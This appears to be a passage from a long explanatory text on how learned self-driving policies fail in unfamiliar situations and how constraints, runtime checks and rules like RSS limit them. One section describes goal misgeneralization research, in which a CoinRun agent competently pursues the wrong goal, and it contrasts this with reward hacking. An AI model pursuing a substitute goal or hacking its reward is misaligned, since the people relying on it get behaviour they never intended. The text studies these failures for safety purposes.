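Unrealistic dangers are harder to filter. Li and colleagues check their generated scenes for physical plausibility, but say their traffic model doesn't yet capture all the ways real people interact, especially pedestrians and cyclists. A car that swerves to avoid a crash also leaves the recorded path, and reconstructed images are least reliable away from that path. In AlpaGym, CAT-K's cars collide far more often than human drivers do, so a policy may learn to guard against their mistakes.

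The search in *World Engine* can find only kinds of danger that someone has already recorded. Waymo says its world model can generate situations that its cars have never encountered. But nobody knows how often an unrecorded event happens, so engineers have no frequency from which to compute its weight.

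## What learned drivers do in situations they never practised

A car on a real road will sometimes meet a situation its policy never practised, however many emergencies engineers stage. The policy may be unprepared because its observations leave out something important, because familiar objects appear in a new arrangement, or because other drivers behave in ways it didn't encounter in training. It may also have learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

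### The network always gives an answer

A policy network produces an action for any input, familiar or not. It gives each possible action a score z and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of action a = e^z(a) / (sum of e^z over all actions)

These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input is. Suppose a policy chooses only between braking and driving on, and on an ordinary road their scores are 1 and 3. It drives on with probability 0.88. If an object that never appeared in training lies across the lane, and its shape happens to change the scores to 0 and 5, the probability of driving on rises to 0.99. The probability measures how strongly the network favours one action over the other, and it can be high in a situation unlike anything in training.

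An even split between actions isn't a reliable warning of an unfamiliar situation either, because a policy can also split evenly between two equally good gaps on a road it has driven many times. The critic's value can look normal in an unfamiliar situation too. For example, GIGAFLOW's critic would give an icy bend about the same value as a dry one. Engineers who want a warning have to build a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

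### Things the observations leave out

When the Tartu researchers tested their policies in CARLA, the cars occasionally hit light poles. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* explains that the researchers had left poles out of the observations because CARLA represents each one as a box that extends over the lane. A street with a pole in the car's path therefore gave the network the same input as an empty street, so more practice could not have taught it to avoid the pole.

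Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduce this problem in GIGAFLOW by representing every static obstacle as a vehicle that never moves. A fallen tree can appear to the policy as a parked car, which it can drive around. But GIGAFLOW's boxes, lane points and stop lines can't represent a flooded street or a police officer's hand signal. Engineers would have to add an input for each, along with practice scenes in which it matters.

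Cameras record floods and hand signals along with everything else in view, but the network has to learn which parts of the picture call for a response. It may learn to rely on details that happen to be the same in every practice scene.

### Familiar objects in new arrangements

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built a test of this kind in CARLA. It has 200 short routes, 219 metres long on average, arranged in 100 pairs. The two routes in a pair share the same road, starting points and traffic, but one of them contains a change that CARLA's standard scenarios lack. There are 17 types of change, in four groups:

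- **Distractions.** A construction site in the opposite lane or a crowd on the pavement, where the car should simply carry on.
- **New obstacles to steer around.** A car parked at an odd angle, or a construction site without its usual signs or cones.
- **New reasons to slow down.** An animal crossing instead of a person, or a car ahead that brakes without brake lights.
- **New behaviour.** A completely blocked road where the car has to stop and wait, or people walking along the lane.

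Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models, and their success rate fell by 22.8% on average. That is a relative figure. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving models that use language, gives the formula:

change = 100 × (score on changed routes − score on standard routes) / (score on standard routes)

In absolute terms, average success fell by 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%.

| Model | What it receives | Success, standard routes | Success, changed routes | Relative change |
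|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written rules) | Exact object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

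All seven learned models were trained by imitating recorded demonstrations, and none by reinforcement learning. The performance of the hand-written driver in the last row hardly dropped, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. Its result therefore shows that the routes can be driven, but not that rules cope better with surprises.

Scores dropped most when the car needed new behaviour. For the four strongest models, a score combining driving quality and success fell by 53.6% in these situations, compared with 33.6% for new obstacles, 7.2% for new reasons to slow down and about 4% for distractions. In one scenario, a wall blocks the whole road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four models' scores fell from almost perfect to zero. Some treated the picture as more road, and even TransFuser++, whose lidar measures distance directly,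 drove into the wall.

In the obstacle tests, PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at an ordinary construction site but 0 when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign, although it received the exact position of every object. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was missing. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, probably because the mailbox stood where cones usually stand. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models link particular objects to particular manoeuvres and don't work out which parts of the road are free.

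Some of the measured drop comes from a difference in difficulty rather than unfamiliarity, because the standard route paired with a blocked road has no obstacle. This mismatch affects the new-behaviour group most. Pairs in which both routes have an obstacle, such as the construction site with and without cones, are better evidence that unfamiliarity itself makes driving worse.

Gerstenecker and colleagues cite GIGAFLOW and CaRL but didn't test either, so these results don't measure how policies trained by crashing would do. There are reasons to expect such policies to do better at some of the tasks. GIGAFLOW penalises contact with any rectangle, whatever its size or position, so its policy should be less likely to rely on cones. Rowe and colleagues found that one network scored 33.2 in a simulator of real streets after self-play training and 20.7 after imitation, though that simulator tests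 aggressive traffic more than strange objects.

Policies trained by reinforcement learning also fail on new road layouts. In CARLA, the Tartu policies sometimes stopped in the middle of a tight turn, even when they had room to finish it. The researchers suspect this happened because the turns were unlike those on the Tartu map.

### Drivers with unfamiliar habits

Self-play exposes a policy to a lot of traffic, but all of it comes from the same network. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a policy this way in PufferDrive, then tested it among other kinds of drivers in the 1,000 most interactive scenes from part of Waymo's recordings. A driver scores 0 for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise it can score up to 100 for comfort and for keeping to its lane.

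The table compares four drivers. PDM is a rule-based planner that makes 15 IDM plans at each step and follows the best. SMART is the imitation model from the traffic experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues.

| Driver under test | Among copies of the self-play policy | Among IDM cars | Among SMART cars | Among recorded cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| IDM | 20.5 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 12.1 |
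| PDM | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| SMART | 33.3 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 37.7 |

The self-play policy did best among its own copies and scored 22% lower among IDM cars. But the other three drivers, which had never trained with the self-play policy, also scored 17 to 27% lower among IDM cars than among its copies. IDM traffic seems to be harder for all four drivers, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the self-play policy's drop comes from unfamiliar habits.

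The collision rates are better evidence. When the policy drove among copies of itself, it caused almost no collisions at any stage of training. Among IDM cars, its at-fault collision rate was about ten times higher and didn't fall steadily over 100 billion steps of training. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, widened the gap. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the policy had overfitted to the drivers it trained with, and that more of the same training doesn't fix this.

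Driving more cautiously among unfamiliar drivers doesn't fully solve the problem either. Distelzweig and colleagues trained another policy with adjustable reward weights, like GIGAFLOW's, and set it to drive aggressively, normally or cautiously among IDM cars. The aggressive version crashed most, but the cautious one crashed slightly more often than the normal one. They suggest that the cautious version's hesitation in dense traffic provoked dangerous situations.

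The Tartu policies had a different problem with cars they hadn't trained with. Sometimes a car driven by one of the policies pulled out to overtake while one of CARLA's rule-based cars was coming the other way. Both braked in time, but neither moved out of the way, so the drive ended. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* lists relying too heavily on other drivers' cooperation as a likely reason for the policies' low scores.

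Distelzweig and colleagues got better results by combining PDM with the self-play policy. PDM drives until all 15 of its plans score zero, usually because something blocks its lane. The learned policy then proposes several actions, and the program simulates each for one second before choosing. In the interactive scenes, this combination beat the learned policy alone in every kind of traffic except traffic made up of the policy's own copies, where the two performed equally well. The benchmark has no traffic lights or stop signs, so it doesn't test whether the combination obeys them.

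### The right skills and the wrong goal

A policy can also fail in a new situation while driving skilfully. Suppose engineers reward a car for getting past construction sites without hitting anyone, and in their simulator the workers always stand behind cones. The policy might learn to stay away from cones, which earns the same reward as staying away from workers. If a worker on a real road then stepped out in front of the cones, the car would steer smoothly around the cones and hit the worker.

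*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) originally defined *goal misgeneralization* as a failure in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning gets a low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it trained on. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has instead lost its capabilities. In reward hacking, a policy earns a high score from a badly written reward, whereas goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is exactly right.

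Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right, avoids enemies and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. They had trained the agent with PPO, the same algorithm used in GIGAFLOW.

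The critic had not learned to value the coin either. Langosco and colleagues recorded its estimates for 950 game images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but the agent ran through the wall in all 114 trials. The policy had apparently learned to move right, and the critic to value being near the wall. If a car's policy and critic had learned different unintended goals in this way, the critic's estimates would be a poor warning that the policy was pursuing the wrong one.

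To make "appears to pursue" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ through an environment:

p_agent(τ) = sum over rewards R of p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over fixed policies d of p(τ | d) × η(d)

One way to identify goal misgeneralization is to compare two explanations of the path a policy takes. p_agent is the probability of the path if the policy is pursuing some reward, and p_device is its probability if the policy is a fixed mechanism with no aim. Both are averages over possible rewards or mechanisms, with weights η for how plausible each one was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization means that the policy earns low reward in the new environment and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability above 99.9% that a policy was goal-directed when it kept walking to where the goal used to be,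 and 7% for a policy that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere. The researchers admit that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so it isn't a practical test for a driving policy.

PlanT 2.0's reliance on cones looks similar, but the model learned by imitation, so it had no training reward and falls outside this definition. The CoinRun result comes from a game, so it doesn't show how often driving policies learn substitute goals. It does show that a correct reward and competent behaviour in training don't rule them out.

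### Construction closures on real freeways

Unusual road conditions also cause trouble for driverless cars in public service. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

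When Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, one of its engineering directors noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also reports that Waymo's cars had entered flooded streets in Georgia and Texas, passed stopped school buses and shut down during a power outage in San Francisco.

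Waymo's cars returned to freeways in July, but the fixes apparently didn't fully solve the problem, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). By then the engineers already knew about construction closures. The recall report had described more than a dozen earlier cases of cars entering closed work zones, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. But closures differ in their signs, cones, vehicles and layout, so correcting the software for known cases may not prepare it for the next one.

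Public information doesn't show whether training caused these errors or, if it did, which training method was responsible. Other parts of Waymo's system could also have contributed. The incidents are evidence that a widely used system can fail in unusual conditions, but not that learning by crashing was at fault. They also barely affect crash statistics. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone doesn't change that figure.

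### What broad practice explains

GIGAFLOW's policy had practised only on synthetic maps, yet it drove well in scenes recorded in several US cities and Singapore, where people drive on the left. These scenes also contained sensor errors, such as hidden road users, missing or wrong traffic-light states, and obstacles that appeared at the last moment.

Some of these situations were less new to the policy than they seem. Its training maps included mirrored versions, and mirroring a map of right-hand traffic produces a map of left-hand traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also randomly hid 40% of the nearby road-edge points and 50% of the lane points. They switched off all the traffic lights in a fifth of episodes, and also removed a fifth of individual lights and a fifth of the groups of lights at junctions. If these three choices were independent, any particular light was missing 1 − 0.8³,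 or about 49%, of the time.

The researchers also converted each benchmark's data into GIGAFLOW's format. No vehicle in training was longer than 7 metres, so they could represent a truck and trailer as two shorter boxes. This made an unfamiliar vehicle look like two familiar ones, but a person had to devise the conversion.

Broad practice therefore explains much of GIGAFLOW's success. The policy handled many combinations of road, traffic and missing information that it had never met, because training had varied each of these separately. Distelzweig and colleagues also credit GIGAFLOW's random reward weights, which gave its traffic many driving styles. They note that this approach takes a very large training budget and that engineers still have to choose the range of weights.

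The kind of variety matters as well as the amount. Cornelisse and colleagues trained self-play policies on different numbers of recorded scenes, without human data, and tested them in interactive traffic among IDM cars.

| Scenes used for self-play | At-fault collisions among IDM cars |
|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% |
| 100 | 28.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% |

Going from 10 scenes to 10,000 cut the rate by a factor of 13, but going to 50,000 did not lower it further. This is probably because extra scenes add new streets and starting positions, while the other drivers are still copies of the same driver. Half an hour of human data added a different kind of variety, and with 100 scenes it lowered the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%.

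Variety can also correct a wrong goal if it separates that goal from the intended one. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues needed more variety in a maze game, where the agent was supposed to find a piece of cheese. The agent kept heading for the top right corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large region during training.

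Two policies that act identically in every situation the simulator produces earn the same return, however differently they would act elsewhere, so training has no basis for choosing between them. If simulated workers always stand behind cones, a policy that avoids cones scores as well as one that avoids people, even after a billion more kilometres. Placing one worker in fifty outside the cones might be enough for training to favour the policy that avoids people, but an engineer has to think to include such cases.

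## Limits placed on a learned driver

Broad practice makes failures rarer, but nobody can check in advance what a policy will do on every road, so engineers also limit what it may do. They can cap the average number of crashes during training, or add a *runtime check*, a separate component that inspects the policy's actions while the car is driving and can override them.

### Learning when some mistakes are unacceptable

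A policy that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict. *Safe exploration* is the problem of doing this when some results are unacceptable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot helicopter that might fly into the ground while it learns. Engineers can program it to climb whenever it gets too low, whatever its policy outputs. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the engineers know all of them, but nobody can list everything that could go wrong on a power grid or a city street.

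Engineers can also let the learner explore only where it could recover from even the worst action, as an aircraft could high above the ground. Alternatively, a person can approve each risky action, though the learner may act too often and too fast for the person to keep up. Kendall and colleagues combined these two ideas when they taught a real car to drive at under 10 km/h with a safety driver on board.

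Another option is to learn from real crashes that do little harm. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) used a drone to collect examples of crashes. They avoided simulation because simulated images differ too much from real ones in cluttered rooms. They also couldn't rely on human pilots, who steer around obstacles and so provide no examples of what to avoid. The drone took off, flew in a random direction until it hit something, returned to its starting point and chose another direction. It crashed 11,500 times in 40 hours of flying in 20 indoor environments.

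An accelerometer recorded each impact. The researchers labelled images from the start of a flight as safe for going straight and those just before the impact as unsafe, then trained a network to tell them apart. To steer, the drone ran the network on the left part, the right part and the whole of its camera image, and turned towards the side that looked safer. The network learned from examples labelled using the crashes, rather than by reinforcement learning.

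In six test environments, the drone averaged between 22 and 115 metres before a collision when the network flew it. Another method, which estimated distances from the camera image, averaged 3 to 26 metres. People who flew the drone using only its camera picture got farther than the network in four of the environments, but the network flew farther in a hallway (115 metres against 96) and in the same hallway with chairs (87 against 69).

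Gandhi and colleagues could let their drone crash because its hull was cheap and easy to replace. They had no sim-to-real gap to close, since every crash involved a real object. A car can't learn this way at city speed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests learning about danger in simulation and then acting more conservatively in the real world. For a driving policy, that means finding limits in simulation that still hold on the road.

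### A limit on the average

With an ordinary crash penalty, engineers set the price of a crash and training determines how many crashes are worth it. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, engineers set the acceptable number of crashes and training finds the price. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The problem, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state formally, is then to

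maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected return of policy π, J_C is its expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. If a crash ends the drive and we ignore discounting, J_C is the probability of crashing on a drive, so setting d to 0.001 allows one crash per 1,000 drives.

A common way to solve this is to fold the limit into the objective with an adjustable penalty λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*:

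L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

Training changes the policy to raise L. It also adjusts λ after each round:

new λ = max(0, λ + α × (J_C − d))

The number α sets how fast λ changes. Suppose λ is 10, α is 1,000, and 40 of the last 10,000 drives ended in a crash. Then J_C is 0.004 and

new λ = 10 + 1,000 × (0.004 − 0.001) = 13

In the next round, the crash penalty λ is 13 points instead of 10. If the crash rate then falls to 0.0005, λ drops by half a point to 12.5. λ also varies a little by chance, because a policy exactly at the limit will have about ten crashes in 10,000 drives, give or take three.

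The multiplier λ grows only while the policy is breaking the limit, so it peaks when the crash rate has come down to d and makes the policy more cautious than necessary. The policy then collects less reward, λ falls, and the crashes return. In tests on simulated robots, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, damped these swings by also letting λ respond to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing. Lagrangian methods still don't guarantee zero violations during learning, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing them with a hard safety filter.

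Achiam and colleagues' own method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), instead restricts each update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. It comes with a guarantee for the updated policy:

J_C ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε/(1 − γ)²

δ limits how far one update can move the policy, γ is the discount, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any situation, from choosing an action with the new policy. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the guarantee allows a cost 1.4 above the limit. A drive that ends at its first crash can't cost more than 1, so in this case the guarantee rules out nothing. The method may do much better in practice, but that has to be measured.

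### What an average allows

Even a policy that meets its limit exactly can be dangerous in particular conditions. Suppose 1% of the training drives take place in fog, and the policy crashes only in fog, on a tenth of those drives. Its overall crash rate is 0.001, which meets the limit, but its crash rate in fog is 100 times higher. If a company then uses the policy in a coastal city where 30% of drives are foggy, three drives in 100 will end in a crash, 30 times the limit. Engineers could set a separate limit for fog, but only if they recognized beforehand that fog needed one.

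Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how unevenly costs are spread across episodes. In one illustration, a policy has no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. They tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with that budget, running each trained policy for 100 episodes. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes. CPO met it on one task, with an average cost of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139 and its reward was about a ninth of what the best policies achieved.

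The researchers then tried constraints aimed at the worst episodes. In navigation among many hazards, the policies stopped earning reward before those episodes came within budget. The same constraints worked on simulated walking robots with a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that such constraints work when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding.

Averaging the cost over only the worst episodes doesn't help if the cost is simply 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. A policy that crashes once in 1,000 drives has an average cost of 0.01 in its worst tenth, which is just ten times its average over all drives. It would help more if the cost measured how severe each crash was. Some methods also come with a proof that the limit holds with high probability throughout training. The proof in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the expected cost,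 not the cost of any single run.

The average also applies only to the world used in training. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested this on simulated diabetes treatment, where patients' bodies respond differently to insulin in ways the policy can't observe directly. Across eight algorithms, policies that met their safety limits on the training patients often broke them on new ones. A learned driver has much the same problem on a road with unfamiliar grip. The researchers then added a program that predicted each patient's blood sugar under several possible actions and steered the policy away from the dangerous ones. For strong policies, this raised the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13 to 14% without retraining.

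### A rule about distance

Engineers can apply the same idea to a car by using rules instead of predictions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of such rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). The work was done at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. No set of rules can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a highway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, given reasonable assumptions about what others will do.

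For a car following another, the worst case is that the car ahead brakes hard while the car behind is still accelerating. The smallest safe gap is

d_min = v_r × ρ + ½ × a_accel × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a_accel)²/(2 × b_min) − v_f²/(2 × b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a_accel during that time and then brakes by at least b_min. The front car brakes by at most b_max.

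Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with illustrative values of ρ = 0.5 s, a_accel = 2, b_min = 5 and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes, by which time it is going 21 m/s, and needs another 44.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. So

d_min = 10.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres

If the gap is smaller than this, the rear car must brake at 5 m/s² or more once its response time has passed, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car ahead, as long as the assumptions hold.

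The rule can supervise a learned policy. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a set-up in which the policy drives until the gap becomes too small, a simple controller then carries out the proper response, and the policy takes over again once there is a comfortable gap. The proof covers only the simple controller, so it doesn't require understanding the policy. The check works even in situations the policy hasn't encountered before.

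The distance rule needs the speeds of both cars, the gap between them and the right values for braking. If the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s², the safe gap is 34 metres, so a car that keeps 30 may still hit it. If worn tyres limit the rear car to 3.5 m/s², it needs 48 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) concludes that this variability makes it hard to ensure safety while leaving the car enough freedom to drive. The rule also doesn't determine where a car should go, so a car could enter a closed freeway lane and keep a safe distance from everything in it.

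Wider sets of rules can catch some of the mistakes that learned drivers make with unfamiliar objects. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) adds a rule-based guard to a driving model without changing the model itself. Without the guard, the model drove into a painted wall, as TransFuser++ did in *Fail2Drive*. In unfamiliar scenarios, the guard raised the model's success rate by 10.6 percentage points, from about 71% to 81%.

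### Checking the plan before driving it

Waymo uses a separate onboard *validation layer* to verify each path that the learned Driver produces before the car follows it. To support this check, Waymo's model outputs explicit objects and road elements along with the internal signals that a network normally passes between its parts. A program can test whether a path crosses a listed object, which it couldn't do with the internal signals alone. Such a check can catch a bad path when the model has perceived the scene correctly, but it would miss an object that the model failed to list. Waymo doesn't say how often the layer rejects a path.

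*CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lets a planner revise its own plan. The policy proposes a half-second movement, chosen from 1,024 options. A second network, the collision critic, predicts whether the movement will lead to a crash within the next 2.5 seconds. If it predicts a crash, the policy receives the rejected movement as an extra input and proposes another. The policy can make up to five corrections per step.

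The researchers trained the policy by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in a learned traffic model, with the corrections on. In Waymax, among rule-based cars, it crashed in 1.68% of scenes, compared with 2.20% for the same policy with the corrections off. Drawing again from the same probabilities, without feeding the rejected proposals back to the policy, lowered the rate only to 2.09%, probably because the new proposals tended to resemble the old ones.

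Practice with the corrections mattered too. Adding them to a policy that had learned only by imitation barely changed the crash rate, which went from 2.34% to 2.31%. A correction puts the car in positions the policy wouldn't have reached by itself, so a policy that has never practised with corrections may drive badly afterwards.

The critic reports a collision when its score passes a threshold, and that threshold greatly affects the driving. The table shows three threshold settings, each with up to five corrections. Progress is the distance covered as a percentage of the recorded driver's.

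| Threshold | Share of collisions caught | Share of alarms that were right | First warning | Crash rate | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 93% | 21% | 3.7 s ahead | 1.47% | 77.5 |
| 0.75 | 74% | 68% | 2.1 s ahead | 1.68% | 94.2 |
| 0.80 | 31% | 87% | 1.0 s ahead | 2.00% | 94.7 |

The collision critic learned from the policy's own drives in the traffic model, so its experience has the same gaps as the policy's. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that a check that depends on machine learning may fail silently on unfamiliar data. Guo and colleagues have some evidence that such checks weaken on unfamiliar data. In Waymax tests, corrections cut the crash rate by 24% when they trained the planner on Waymo's recordings, but by 11%, from 2.93% to 2.62%, when they trained it on nuPlan's.

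### Estimating when to be careful

A car would be safer if it slowed down in unfamiliar situations. One way to detect them is to train several critics from different random starting points and measure how much their outputs differ. The critics learn similar values for situations that come up often in training, but their values may differ widely elsewhere. At a familiar junction, five critics might output 0.50, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.48, a spread (standard deviation) of 0.014. In an unfamiliar situation they might output 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.4, a spread of 0.41.

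*Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Uddin, Raza and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement among a group of critics, along with an estimate of observation noise, to make the policy's actions less random when uncertainty is high. In CARLA, the full method had 0.006 collisions per kilometre, against 0.009 without the group of critics. That is six collisions against nine in 1,000 kilometres, a difference that chance could easily produce in a short test. Reducing randomness also keeps the policy closer to its preferred action, which is cautious only if the preferred action is itself cautious. The critics run only during training, to save computing time, so they can't provide a warning on the road.

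An uncertainty estimate can widen the car's safety margins if it runs while the car is driving. If the measured gap might be off by 5 metres, the car in the RSS example would keep 34 metres instead of 29. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews a method that continuously adjusts its margin to the uncertainty, and another that uses only motion sensors when the cameras fail.

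These methods need an uncertainty estimate that rises in unfamiliar situations. They detect fog, flickering detections and strange objects on which the networks disagree. They miss anything the observations leave out, such as ice in GIGAFLOW, where five critics would all give similar, wrong estimates.

When a check raises an alarm, something else has to drive. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a network to predict when their policy's steering would differ too much from a reference driver's, and then let the reference driver take over. The reference driver was a rule-based program with access to the exact state of the track in their racing simulator. A driverless car usually has no better driver on board, so it slows down or stops.

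### When stopping is the mistake

Stopping as a last resort keeps a car from running into anything, but it can leave the car in a dangerous place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US Route 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that the car couldn't continue and there was no shoulder, so it stopped in the right lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, in the rain.

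Four vehicles drove around it. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV coming off the ramp tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

At 20 m/s, a driver who takes a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 60 metres to stop. Drivers who noticed the Waymo only at the end of the ramp had 30 metres and had to swerve. The Waymo had hit nobody, and it would not have broken the RSS rule on following distance, which makes the car behind responsible for the gap. The hazard came from the limit that kept the car off a freeway it wasn't approved for.

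In March 2026, a passenger in Miami reported that a Waymo had braked abruptly at the edge of its permitted area and blocked a highway ramp for 45 minutes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos and found that when the cars did make mistakes, they were almost always too cautious.

But moving can be worse. In 2023, another vehicle threw a woman in front of a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The Cruise car braked but ended up on top of her, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. In Arizona in November 2025, a Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had got out while it was moving, and it stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes. The right action depended on what was under the car and what was coming up behind it, and a fallback that only brakes uses neither fact.

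### The cost of a stricter check

A runtime check limits the worst actions of a policy that nobody fully understands, but it can only act on what the car perceives. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), the controllers drove safely in all 54 simulated test scenarios when given perfect observations, but hit the car ahead or left the lane in 45 of them when using a learned perception system. A program that corrected the perception during driving made 33 of the 45 safe. In the other 12, the perception errors fell outside the range that the researchers had estimated from data, so the proof behind the method no longer applied. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* describes combining a check's guarantees with uncertain perception as an open problem.

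Engineers can allow for larger errors by making a check stricter, but the car then becomes hesitant. If the RSS rule assumed that the car ahead could stop instantly, the safe gap at 20 m/s would grow from 29 metres to 54. On a busy highway, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that size, and the car would have to brake each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such an assumption doesn't allow a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the values the rule assumes.

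Even modest margins have drawbacks. The rule-based guard that did so well in unfamiliar scenarios lowered a combined driving score by 2.5% in familiar ones, where it intervened unnecessarily. Kwon and colleagues had to switch off their program's predictions when a patient's blood sugar was slightly low, because small errors in that range caused repeated corrections. That left the policy in control when blood sugar was close to dangerous levels.

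False alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms as the policy improves. At the middle threshold, 32% of the alarms from Guo and colleagues' critic were false. If the policy became ten times safer and the critic raised as many false alarms, more than 80% of its alarms would be false. An unnecessary sudden stop can itself cause a crash.

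## How much evidence would show that a learned driver is safe

A car with a well-trained policy and good runtime checks will still crash sometimes, and its developer needs to know how often. The worst crashes are the hardest to measure because even human drivers rarely have them. The United States has about one road death per 100 million miles driven, so engineers could test a dangerous car for years before it killed anyone.

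### Three divided by the miles

Let p be the probability that a mile of driving leads to a death. The probability of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If p were large, a clean record would be very unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

upper bound on p = 3/n

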